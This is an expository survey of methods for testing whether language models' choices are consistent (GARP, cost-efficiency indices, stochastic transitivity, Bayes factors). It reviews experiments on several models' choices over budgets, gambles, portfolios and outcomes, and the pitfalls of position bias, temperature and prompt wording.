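In the framework of Oesterheld and colleagues, the agent picks an option in each round and estimates the reward it will receive. A hypothesis is an efficiently computable rule that recommends an option and promises a certain reward. To meet the standard, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must also keep testing the hypothesis's recommendations, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards fall short of the promises. Agents that meet this standard provably learn to value gambles like the π tickets at their average payoff.

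An agent is boundedly optimal if it runs the best program for a range of environments that someone has specified in advance. Bounded inductive rationality doesn't require that specification, only that the agent not ignore any simple strategy that reliably delivers more than the agent expects. This standard applies only in the long run, so an agent could make absurd choices for its first million rounds and still meet it.

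Bounded optimality and bounded inductive rationality are both hard to use as tests of behaviour. A tester can refute a claim of bounded optimality by finding a better program for the same machine, but can confirm one only by ruling out every other program. No finite record of choices can refute a claim of bounded inductive rationality. Unlike the consistency axioms, both standards also need an external measure of success, either a utility function or a stream of rewards.

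## How consistency is measured from choices

Testing the consistency axioms requires no outside measure of success, but a tester has to turn them into conditions that a finite set of answers can satisfy or violate. Researchers mostly use two designs. In one, the agent divides a budget among goods at different prices. In the other, it chooses between two options at a time, often repeatedly.

### Purchases that contradict each other

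Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on apples and bread, and makes one purchase at each of two sets of prices.

| Price of an apple and a loaf | Cost of 2 apples and 4 loaves | Cost of 4 apples and 2 loaves | What the agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | $10 | $8 | 2 apples and 4 loaves |
| $2 and $1 | $8 | $10 | 4 apples and 2 loaves |

Each time, the agent could have bought the other basket and had $2 left for more food. If it always wants more of both goods, the first purchase implies that it strictly prefers the basket with more bread, and the second implies that it strictly prefers the other basket.

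GARP extends this reasoning to chains of purchases. Basket X is revealed preferred to basket Y if the agent bought X when Y cost the same or less, or if a chain of such purchases leads from X to Y. GARP requires that if X is revealed preferred to Y, then X cost at least as much as Y when the agent bought Y.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits it, meaning that every purchase maximizes the function under its budget. His theorem also gives a direct way to check. The tester looks for a utility u for each basket and a positive number λ for each purchase, which represents the value of an extra dollar at that point. For every pair of purchases s and t, these numbers must satisfy

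u(s) − u(t) ≤ λ(t) × (cost of basket s − cost of basket t),

with both costs at the prices of purchase t. In the example, the first purchase requires u(2) − u(1) ≤ −2λ(1), and the second requires u(1) − u(2) ≤ −2λ(2). Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ(1) + λ(2)), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

GARP tests whether choices fit some utility function over baskets, so an agent can pass without maximizing expected utility. Suppose the goods are tickets that pay $1 if tomorrow is rainy and tickets that pay $1 if it is dry. With $5, an agent buys two rain tickets at $2 each and one dry ticket at $1. With $50 and the prices reversed, it buys 10 rain tickets and 20 dry ones. These purchases satisfy GARP because the agent could not have afforded the larger basket the first time. But a risk-averse agent would buy more rain tickets at twice the price only if it thought rain at least twice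 as likely as dry weather, and the second purchase implies that it thought dry weather at least twice as likely as rain. No single set of beliefs fits both. For such cases Andrews recommends a stricter condition by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, which a finite record of choices satisfies exactly when one set of beliefs and one concave utility function can explain the whole record.

### Measuring the size of a contradiction

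GARP gives only a pass or a fail. Afriat's cost efficiency index measures how far a record is from passing. The tester shrinks every budget by the same fraction when working out what else the agent could have afforded. In the example, the rejected basket cost 80% of the budget each time, so the contradiction disappears once the budgets shrink to 80%, and the index is 0.8.

Afriat's index depends on the worst contradiction, not on how many there are. If an agent makes 100 purchases and only two conflict in this way, its index is still 0.8. The Houtman–Maks index counts the largest set of purchases that are consistent with each other, which would be 99 out of 100. Varian's index can cut each budget by a different amount, so it can leave the budgets for the other 98 purchases unchanged. Both are hard to compute for large records. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues, in *Goodness of fit measures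 for revealed preference tests*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for Afriat's index but prove that computing Varian's is NP-hard. They also prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Houtman–Maks index to within a constant factor.

The cost efficiency index can also miss a contradiction. Suppose the agent's second basket is four apples and three loaves, for which it pays $11. At the first prices, this basket would have cost exactly $10, the same as the first basket. At the second prices, the agent passed up the first basket even though it cost only $8. These purchases violate GARP, but any cut to the first budget, however small, makes the second basket unaffordable, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that such ties have probability zero if the tester draws prices independently from continuous distributions, the agent spends its whole budget, and each choice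 depends only on its own prices and budget. Under these conditions, an index of 1 almost surely means the record satisfies GARP.

Money-pump measures express a contradiction in dollars. In the original example, a trader who knows the agent's plans can buy the basket with more apples for $8 at the first prices and sell the agent the basket with more bread for $10. At the second prices, the trader can buy the basket with more bread for $8 and sell the agent the basket with more apples for $10. The trader ends with no goods and $4 of the $20 the agent spent. In the example with a tie, the trader makes nothing on the first day and $3 on the second, so the money-pump measure detects the contradiction that the index missed.

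However, these measures can change abruptly. If the agent in the tied example buys very slightly more than four apples the second time, its second basket costs more than $10 at the first prices. GARP then holds, and a money-pump measure based on GARP drops from $3 to zero.

Economists disagree about which trades to count. Two earlier measures take the average or the maximum profit a trader could make over cycles that violate GARP. Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, instead measure the total profit a trader could make from the whole record of choices. They prove that this total equals the least amount by which the agent must have overpaid for what it got, whatever its utility function. But the trader can also profit from some agents that satisfy GARP. Suppose a tester gives an agent $1 when apples cost $1 and $4 when they cost $2, and the agent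 spends everything on apples. It buys one apple and then two, which satisfies GARP. A trader could still make $1 by buying two apples at the lower price and one at the higher price. This loss would be a fair criticism of a shopper who manages their own savings, but not of this agent, because the tester set its budgets.

### How often random choices pass

A good score is informative only if a worse agent would probably have scored lower. Economists usually compare an agent's score with that of an agent that picks a random point on each budget line.

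In the apples and bread example, a random agent contradicts itself only if both purchases fall on the part of the budget line that was also affordable at the other prices. This part is a third of each line, so the probability of a contradiction is 1/9 and the agent passes 89% of the time. Its average cost efficiency index is about 0.98, which would look excellent if reported without the random benchmark. With ten random purchases at each set of prices, the chance of passing falls to about 3%.

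Andrews notes that Chen and colleagues, who tested GPT-3.5 in this way in 2023, used only two goods and fairly few budgets. Testers can make such experiments more demanding because asking a language model more questions costs little, and Andrews suggests using a second model to search for budgets likely to expose contradictions. Habit, like random choice, is worth ruling out. For example, an agent that always spends half its money on each good satisfies GARP at any prices, because its purchases maximize the number of apples times the number of loaves. This may be a real preference or just a habit of splitting things evenly, and more budgets of the same kind will not distinguish the two.

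A transitivity test on pairwise choices is better at detecting random answers when it includes more options. With three options, six of the eight possible patterns of answers are transitive, so an agent that chooses at random passes 75% of the time. With five options, 120 of 1,024 patterns are transitive, so it passes 12% of the time. With seven, it passes 0.24% of the time.

### What a prompt may leave out

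Budget tests assume that the agent always wants more. Without this assumption, any purchases would fit a utility function that gives every basket the same value. The tests also assume that leftover money is worthless. Participants in an economics experiment often receive what they choose, so they have a reason to spend everything. But a language model asked to buy apples and bread with $10 may sensibly stop when it has enough for dinner.

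If a model has $10 to spend on two goods and spends only $8, the result depends on how the tester defines the budget. If the budget is $10, this one purchase is a contradiction, with a consistency index of 0.8, because the model could have bought more of both goods. If the tester defines the budget as whatever the model spent, as is common, the analysis ignores the unspent $2. A prompt should therefore say what the goods are for, that more is better, and that unspent money is lost.

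The model must also choose for the same purpose throughout. If the prompt does not say who the food is for, the model may choose for a family in one question and a student in the next. It may also treat a high price as a sign of quality, which makes expensive bread and cheap bread different goods. If it can buy only whole units, it may be unable to spend the whole budget.

### Transitivity for choices that vary

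Pairwise choices need no prices, so a tester can use them for options such as jokes or moral violations. But agents often answer the same question differently on different occasions, and the transitivity axiom says nothing about frequencies. Write P(A, B) for the probability that the agent picks A over B. Researchers have proposed several versions of transitivity for such probabilities:

- **Weak stochastic transitivity:** if P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A, C) is at least 1/2.
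- **Strong stochastic transitivity:** under the same condition, P(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of P(A, B) and P(B, C).
- **Mixture of transitive orders:** the agent follows a complete ranking on every occasion, but the ranking can change between occasions.

On the mixture model, P(A, B) is the total probability of the rankings that put A above B. Any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C, which implies that

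P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

For up to five options, some mixture of rankings reproduces the probabilities if and only if this inequality holds for every three options in every order. Larger sets need further conditions. For seven options, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks directly by computer whether some weighting of all 5,040 possible rankings reproduces the probabilities.

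| P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Weak | Strong | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

An agent that chooses A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time and A over C 60% of the time satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, because it chooses A over C at least half the time. It violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require it to choose A over C at least 70% of the time. An agent would produce these frequencies if it followed the ranking ABC (A best, C worst) 40% of the time, BCA 30%, ACB 20% and CAB 10%.

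In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober describe a professor whose student repeatedly offers her a choice between two of three meeting places, A, B and C. She always picks the one closer to that day's classroom. She teaches equally often in three buildings, from which the places rank ABC, BCA and CAB from nearest to farthest. Over many weeks, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Her majority choices form a cycle even though her preferences are never cyclic on any given day. Another professor, who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each but A over C only 70% of the time, looks more consistent because her majority choices form the ranking ABC. Yet no mixture of rankings fits her choices, because the two 90% figures would require A to rank above C at least 80% of the time.

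The term "random utility model" has a general and a narrow sense. In the general sense, utilities can vary in any way between occasions, which is equivalent to a mixture of transitive orders, apart from ties. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) uses the term for a narrower family, in which each option has one fixed score and independent noise affects each comparison. These models imply strong stochastic transitivity, because the gap in score between A and C is the sum of the gaps between A and B and between B and C. Frequencies of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 therefore rule out the narrow family but not the general one.

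A sensible agent may also fail strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose the agent that cannot rank the Fabergé egg against its wedding album, with or without a dollar added to the egg, picks the album half the time in both cases. It always picks the egg and dollar over the egg alone, so strong stochastic transitivity would require it to always pick the egg and dollar over the album. Its choices still satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and fit a mixture of preference orders.

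### Why counting cycles is misleading

A simpler method is to ask each question once and count the cycles, but this counts random errors as inconsistency. An agent with one fixed ranking has no cycles in its preferences, yet if it gives the wrong answer to a random 10% of questions, its answers will form cycles in 9% of all triples. With 50 options, that is about 1,760 cycles.

The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far an agent is from a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, with one exception. Preferring 0 to 2 creates one cycle, while preferring 0 to 101 creates 100, though only one pair is out of place in each case.

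Asking each question many times and recording the majority answer removes occasional slips but does not help if the agent is indifferent. If it chooses at random within each pair of three options, the majority answers form a cycle a quarter of the time, for any odd number of repetitions. Close frequencies are also hard to tell apart. With 100 repetitions of each question, the gap between observed frequencies of 0.7 and 0.6 is only about 1.5 standard errors, so an apparent failure of strong stochastic transitivity could easily be chance.

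A null model describes what noise alone would produce. Chawla and colleagues score each option by its average win rate against all the others. They fit a curve that predicts how often one option beats another from the gap between their scores, assuming only that a larger gap never makes a win less likely. They use this curve to simulate 1,000 data sets, each with as many comparisons as the real one, and measure how far each falls short of strong stochastic transitivity. If the real shortfall is larger than almost all the simulated ones, noise around a single ranking is a poor explanation. The agent may be switching between rankings, like the professor, or its noise may be correlated across options, as with the egg and the egg with a dollar. The test is also approximate, because it uses average win rates in place of the underlying scores.

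The choice of statistical method can reverse a finding of inconsistency. In 1969 Amos Tversky had people choose 20 times between every pair from a set of five gambles and concluded that some had intransitive preferences. In 1985 Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne reanalysed the data with a test suited to inequalities and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was statistically significant. Regenwetter and colleagues report that many more researchers went on citing Tversky's conclusion than the correction.

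Failing to find a violation does not establish transitivity. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, therefore use Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. They count a Bayes factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for a transitive model and one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it. If all choice probabilities are equally likely beforehand, the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of possible probabilities that the model allows. For weak stochastic transitivity, this limit is about 8.5 with five options but only 1.33 with three, so no amount of data on three options could provide substantial support.

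### Order and wording

Position bias, the tendency to pick an option because of where it is listed, can make a language model look consistent or inconsistent depending on how the tester orders the options. If the tester lists every pair alphabetically, a model that always picks the first option will choose A over B, B over C, and A over C, which is a consistent ranking. If the tester lists C before A in the last pair, the same model will choose C over A, and its choices will form a cycle.

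The usual remedy is to ask every question in both orders and average the results. For this model, the average is 50% for every pair, which passes every form of stochastic transitivity even though the model ignores the options entirely. Averaging can therefore hide a violation. It can also create one, as in an example from Wasson and colleagues. Under one condition, P(A, B), P(B, C) and P(A, C) are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, which fits the ranking ABC. Under another, they are 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which fits BCA. The averages are 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, so the majority choices form a cycle.

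It is safer to test each order of the options separately and report how often the answer changes. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat transitivity, insensitivity to order and insensitivity to negation as three separate properties. A model is insensitive to negation if, for instance, it gives compatible answers when asked which option is worse instead of which is better. A model may also favour the label "A" over "B" whatever the letters stand for, so Chawla and colleagues assign random letters to the options.

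How a tester should treat rewordings of the same choice depends on what they want to measure. Song and colleagues present each gamble in six formats, writing the chance of winning as a fraction or a percentage and the prize as a bare number, with a dollar sign, or with the word "dollars". They analyse each format separately. Andrews would instead count contradictions between paraphrases as violations. A model that ranks gambles consistently within each format, but differently for fractions and percentages, passes every separate test and may fail a test that combines the formats. A tester who wants to know whether the model has one set of preferences should use the combined test, but only the separate tests can locate the problem.

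### Reading the answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the options are labelled "1" and "2", the tester can either sample many answers or read the probabilities of the two labels directly. Reading them gives an exact choice probability from one query. But some companies don't provide these probabilities, and the first token may not match the answer the model would give if it wrote at length.

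Sampled answers depend on temperature, a setting that controls how closely they follow the model's probabilities. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most probable answer. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 then all become 1, and the failure of strong stochastic transitivity disappears. The professor's probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 become 1, 1 and 0, which is a fixed cycle. Higher temperatures push every probability towards 1/2. At temperature 1, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 do not fit any mixture of orders, but at temperature 2 they become 0.75, 0.75 and 0.60, which do.

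Each question should normally start a new conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers may make later ones match, which hides inconsistency, and statistical tests assume that repeated answers are independent.

Most tests force the model to pick one of two options, so the recorded answers always satisfy completeness. Forced choice also produces many pairs in which the model picks each option about half the time, and false cycles are most common among these pairs. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that forced choices test for a strict ranking, a much stronger requirement than transitivity. Five options have 120 strict rankings but about a thousand times as many transitive relations, including those with ties and unranked pairs.

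Allowing "no preference" as an answer avoids this problem but gives the model an easy way to pass, since a model that never states a preference never contradicts itself. The tester should report how often the model gives this answer, and ask again after slightly improving one option. If the tester discards refusals, the model may appear to have a firm preference between two options that it refused to compare nine times out of ten, because only the remaining answers are counted.

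Results also depend on whether the model can reason before it answers. Comparing a 7/24 chance of $5.00 with an 8/24 chance of $4.75 takes some arithmetic (the average payouts are about $1.46 and $1.58), and a model that has to answer in one token may contradict itself only because it couldn't calculate first. Reasoning can remove such errors, but it can also hide how the model behaves without it. A model that recognizes a textbook gamble may calculate the average payouts and choose by them, then ignore averages when it manages a customer's money. With reasoning on, the first token no longer contains the answer, so the tester has to sample complete responses, and different lines of reasoning may lead to different choices. To predict how a system will behave in use, a tester should use the same reasoning setting as its users.

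## Experiments with money, risk and budgets

Most consistency experiments on language models use money, because testers can easily vary amounts and probabilities. In 2023 Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to divide budgets in four domains: risk, time, food and sharing with others. Andrews reports that its cost efficiency index, on which 1 means fully consistent choices, averaged above 0.997 in every domain, higher than people score in comparable experiments. But the experiment used few goods and budgets, which left little opportunity for inconsistent choices.

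The result also may not hold for a model that has been assigned a role. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that assigning a model an expert role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Companies often assign roles to the models in their products, so testing a model without its role may overestimate the product's consistency.

### Gambles between Llama models' first and second options

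Song and colleagues tested transitivity by having ten of Meta's Llama models choose between pairs of gambles. The models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Half were base models, which only continue text, and half were chat or instruct models, which Meta had trained further to respond to users. The gambles came from five sets that psychologists had used with people. In one set, the chance of winning rises from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize falls from $5.00 to $4.00. Each model chose between every pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds. The ten models made 60,000 choices in all.

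For each model, set and format, the researchers calculated one Bayes factor for weak stochastic transitivity and one for the mixture of transitive orders. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors gave substantial evidence against transitivity, and ten of these were against the mixture. Seven of the 11 came from one small model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, and none from a base model. Six occurred in the format that gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign. Song and colleagues suspect that the additional training caused the failures but did not test this.

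The low failure rate shows that cycles were rare, but not that the models weighed the chances of winning against the prizes. Song and colleagues combined the two orders of each pair, which can hide position bias. Choices from a model that always picked the first gamble would support the mixture model with a Bayes factor close to the maximum of about 20. A model that compared only the prizes would also pass.

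### Choices between portfolios

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had models trade expected return against risk. They tested seven open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, and five proprietary ones. Each question described two investment portfolios by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how much the return varies). The model had to choose one by answering with a single letter, without reasoning first.

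Buchanan and Foster read the open-weight models' preferences from their token scores, which a model converts into token probabilities. At temperature 1, the score for "A" minus the score for "B" is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A. For proprietary models that hide these scores, they estimated the odds from 20 to 50 repeated answers. They averaged most results over both orders of the options. Each open-weight model answered about 7,800 two-option questions.

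| Property | What earns a score of 1 | Scores of the 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All the probability goes to the permitted letters. | 0.758 to 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | The model favours a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | As one portfolio improves step by step from worse than another to better, the model's preference switches. | 1.000 for all |
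| Transitivity | A model that favours A over B and B over C also favours A over C. | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | The model picks each of two identical portfolios equally often. | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both others does not change the odds between those two. | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The names of the completeness and continuity tests are misleading. The completeness test only requires a model to answer with a permitted letter, so a model with a preferential gap can get a perfect score. The continuity test gradually changes a portfolio's return and risk, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern continuity axiom concerns mixtures of lotteries.

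The transitivity scores are more informative. They count only triples in which the first two answers form a chain, so a model choosing at random would score about 0.5. The seven open-weight models scored between 0.957 and 1.000. Three of the proprietary models scored 1.000, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857. When Buchanan and Foster reworded the question, the scores of two open-weight models fell to about 0.89. A third of the pairs in this test included a portfolio that was better in both respects, which made cycles easier to avoid.

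All 12 models were averse to risk. Buchanan and Foster summarized each model's choices with the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in per cent, and a larger β means more aversion to risk. Suppose one portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and another has 12% and 35%. The second has the higher utility if β is below about 0.0054. Qwen 3 8B, an Alibaba model with a β of 0.003, should take the riskier portfolio, and Ministral 3 8B, a Mistral model with a β of 0.011, should take the safer one.

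But Ministral's β fell to 0.004 when the researchers presented the same portfolios in a compact table, low enough to reverse its choice in this example. Its transitivity score was 0.994 with the original wording and 0.893 with the table. A model can therefore be mostly consistent within each wording while its attitude to risk changes between them. For a customer who lets such a model invest money, that change could matter more than an occasional cycle.

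### Identical portfolios and irrelevant ones

Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity. A score of 0.8 means choosing one of two identical portfolios 60% of the time, and a score of 0.01 means choosing it 99.5% of the time. All the open-weight models except Google's Gemma 4 tended to choose the first option, which is harmless when the portfolios are identical.

The habit matters when the options are different but close in value. Buchanan and Foster checked how often the open-weight models chose the same position after the two portfolios swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both return and risk, so a test limited to such comparisons would miss the bias. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with a higher risk, and in 42% where the researchers had matched the portfolios to be about equally good.

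The scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives overstate how much the models' choices changed. A comparison scores 0.5 if adding the poor portfolio triples the odds between the original two, or cuts them to a third. Gemma 4's average of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change. But if a model chooses A over B 99% of the time, and 90% of the time after the tester adds a third portfolio, the odds fall from 99 to 9 and the score is only 0.17, although the model still clearly favours A. Buchanan and Foster therefore describe the models' rankings as relatively stable and the strength of their preferences as unstable.

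Buchanan and Foster also found that models with a strong position bias tended to have low independence scores, and they suggest that the two problems are related. Another possible explanation is that the measure gives lower scores to models with stronger preferences, because the same proportional change in the gap between token scores affects the odds more when the gap is larger. Among the open-weight models, those whose token scores responded most to a portfolio's utility generally had the lowest independence scores. They also trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to favour better portfolios, each with a different strength of preference. The independence score fell from 0.95 for the version with the weakest preferences to 0.50 for the one with the strongest. Low scores are therefore poor evidence that a third option would change what a model chooses.

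### How closely choices follow expected utility

Instead of testing axioms one by one, Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, estimates how reliably an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The statistical model assumes that the agent has beliefs and utilities, and that it chooses option i with probability

P(i) = exp(αη(i)) / Σ exp(αη(j)),

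where η(i) is the expected utility of option i, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and the sum runs over all the options. The number α is the agent's sensitivity. An agent with an α of zero chooses at random, and a higher α means that it picks the best option more often. If two options differ by 0.1 in expected utility, an agent with an α of 20 picks the better one 88% of the time.

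Helzner tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on two tasks. In one, the model chose among insurance claims that might need investigation. In the other, it chose among gambles that paid up to $3 on coloured balls drawn from urns, some with unclear odds. The model first wrote an assessment of each claim or gamble, then used these assessments to choose among two to four of them at a time. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five temperatures, or about 6,000 choices in total across both models.

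On the urn task, GPT-4o's estimated sensitivity fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 52 at temperature 1.5. It also fell on the insurance task, by about 25 per unit of temperature. A useful measure should show such a decline, because a higher temperature makes answers more random. Claude's estimates on the insurance task showed no clear trend as the temperature rose from 0 to 1 (71, 53, 73, 71 and 55). Temperature may still have affected Claude. Helzner calculates that the experiment could reliably detect only a decline of at least about 36 per unit, so it would probably have missed one as large as GPT-4o's.

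These numbers do not rank the two models by rationality. Sensitivity depends on which options the tester offers and on the beliefs and utilities that the analysis attributes to the agent. 300 choices barely determine those beliefs and utilities. For example, Helzner's analysis may give a high sensitivity to an ambiguity-averse agent by treating it as pessimistic about urns with unknown odds. The measure works better for comparing one system under different settings, though even then it covers the written assessments as well as the final choice.

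### Whether reasoning helps

Tak and colleagues, who found that models comply better with the four axioms when they reason first, scored each axiom by the share of tests a model passed:

- **Completeness:** the model gives the same answer when the two options swap places. It may answer "indifferent" but not that the options are incomparable.
- **Transitivity:** the model's choices among three options do not form a cycle.
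- **Continuity:** the model chooses between $20 for certain and a gamble on $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five percentage points, it switches to the gamble once and does not switch back.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third lottery into both options does not reverse the model's choice.

The advantage of reasoning held across model families and sizes. In the questions on continuity and independence, the model was told to maximize its monetary gain. It could pass both tests by calculating average payouts, whatever it would have preferred without that instruction. Some of the independence questions were also much easier than the Allais pair. One offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases, so anyone who wants more money should choose the first. The results on completeness and transitivity are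 better evidence about a model's own preferences, because many of those questions specified no goal.

Buchanan and Foster asked four open-weight models, each with 8 or 9 billion parameters, to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. This increased the estimated position bias in all four, and in Qwen 3 8B the bias switched from favoring the first option to favoring the second. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first was worth roughly as much as 5 extra percentage points of expected return without reasoning, and 15 with it.

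The two studies' results may differ because they asked different kinds of questions. Buchanan and Foster estimated the bias from choices between portfolios where neither option was better in both respects, while Tak and colleagues included a choice between $20 and $30. A model can easily work out which sum is larger, but no amount of reasoning can determine how much risk an unnamed investor should take. Neither study tested the strongest reasoning models of 2026, which may handle close choices better.

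### Arithmetic and familiar problems

Ranking gambles by average payout satisfies all four axioms, so a high score may show only that a model can do the arithmetic. Tak and colleagues tested for this by offering models a choice between a sure amount and a gamble, without telling them what to maximize. The sure amounts ranged from $10 to $100, and each gamble's average payout was 5% to 15% above or below the sure amount.

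With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B switched from the sure amount to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff equaled the sure amount. Its choices implied that it valued each extra dollar about equally and weighted outcomes nearly in proportion to their stated probabilities. Without reasoning, several models' choices hardly depended on which option had the higher average payoff. Much of the improvement with reasoning on money questions could therefore come from calculating averages.

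This cannot explain the transitivity of the models in the portfolio experiment, because they answered without reasoning and all gave up some expected return to reduce risk. They may still have followed a simple rule for trading return against risk, since each question stated both directly.

Models that calculate averages can also be inconsistent in tasks that have no average to calculate, such as pricing household items. Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, with reasoning on, to price items such as a mug and a notebook. On average, it would sell an item it owned for as little as $5.17 but pay as much as $7.89 for one it did not own. People usually demand more for an item they own than they would pay to get it. If the model traded at its stated prices, someone could buy the items from it and sell them back at an average profit of $2.72 each. Its selling prices stayed below its buying prices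 when the researchers reworded the sale so that a person asked to buy a gift the model had received. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful may make them reluctant to charge high prices.

Models may also recognize well-known problems and repeat the recommended answers. Song and colleagues used gambles from published experiments, including Tversky's 1969 study, so the training data for their Llama models may have included discussions of them. Buchanan and Foster built their portfolios from a grid of returns and risks, which makes memorized answers less likely. A direct test would compare a model's answers to a famous problem with its answers to a version that has the same structure but different numbers and wording.

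A model may also treat a question as a test even if it has never seen the problem before. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-8B a choice between $20 and $30, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the question was testing whether it knew it could not receive money. The reasoning concluded that the answer should be "indifferent", but the model then chose the $30. That choice looks sensible, but the written reasoning does not explain it.

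### Copying human preferences

A model that recognizes a human experiment could also reproduce what the participants did. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) studied this in *Mimicry Without Understanding* with GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B, using two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told the models that the currencies were worth exactly the same but that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a fixed amount of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

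In 400 sessions of six choices each, the models chose the fixed amount more often when it was in the currency that people preferred. This effect weakened when the fixed amount fell from 10 to 5, so the models gave some weight to what they would give up by copying people. Copying a popular preference can be reasonable, because people may know something about a currency that isn't in the prompt.

A second experiment, also with 400 sessions, removed that justification. The researchers told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would make the same choice, so the choice is no evidence of which currency people like better. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen.

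Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. They gave the models summaries of three scientific reviews, with estimates that people weight losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models then accepted or rejected coin tosses that could win or lose a few dollars. Models given higher estimates showed more loss aversion, even though the research described it as a bias. However, the prompt included an instruction to answer using only the information provided, so some of this effect may have come from following that instruction.

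These experiments show that a short description of what people chose can change a model's choices. They do not show directly that models acquire biases from their training data, because the human behaviour was described in the prompt. A consistency test would not necessarily detect such a change, since a model that weighted every loss 1.96 times as heavily as a gain could still rank all the coin tosses without a cycle.

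## Experiments with values and states of the world

A model can choose consistently between sums of money by calculating averages, but it can't calculate whether a kayak is better than a national carbon tax. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had language models make thousands of comparisons like this. They concluded that the models have coherent values, which become more coherent as models become more capable. Three experiments from 2026 used closer options or stricter tests and found much more inconsistency.

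### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes. Some are about the model itself, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others are about the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates the Earth. Each question asked which of two outcomes the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers tested 23 models at temperature 1. They asked each question ten times in each order and pooled the 20 answers.

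The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, of which the researchers used 8,965 to estimate each model's utilities. An algorithm chose most of these pairs in rounds, favouring outcomes that seemed close in value and that it had seldom used. The researchers then fitted a random utility model in which the utility of each outcome x varies around an average μ(x) with standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

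P(x, y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If two outcomes have averages one unit apart and standard deviations of 1, the model should choose the better one 76% of the time. If the averages are three units apart, it should do so 98% of the time.

If a model has coherent preferences, the fitted numbers should also predict its choices within pairs left out of the fitting. For GPT-4o, they predicted the more frequent answer for 92.0% of such pairs, compared with 50.3% when the researchers replaced a model's answers with coin flips. GPT-4o was also decisive, giving its more frequent answer to a question 90.3% of the time on average, compared with 58.7% for the coin flips.

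The researchers also drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated how often a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. The rate fell as models became more capable and was below 1% for the largest ones.

A low cycle rate is fairly easy to achieve. If a model chooses between outcomes according to a perfect ranking of all 500, except that it reverses its choice between two that are five places apart, only 4 of the 498 possible third outcomes form a cycle with that pair. Most random sets of three also contain outcomes of very different value, such as a mug, a horse and the asteroid, which any model that understands the descriptions can rank.

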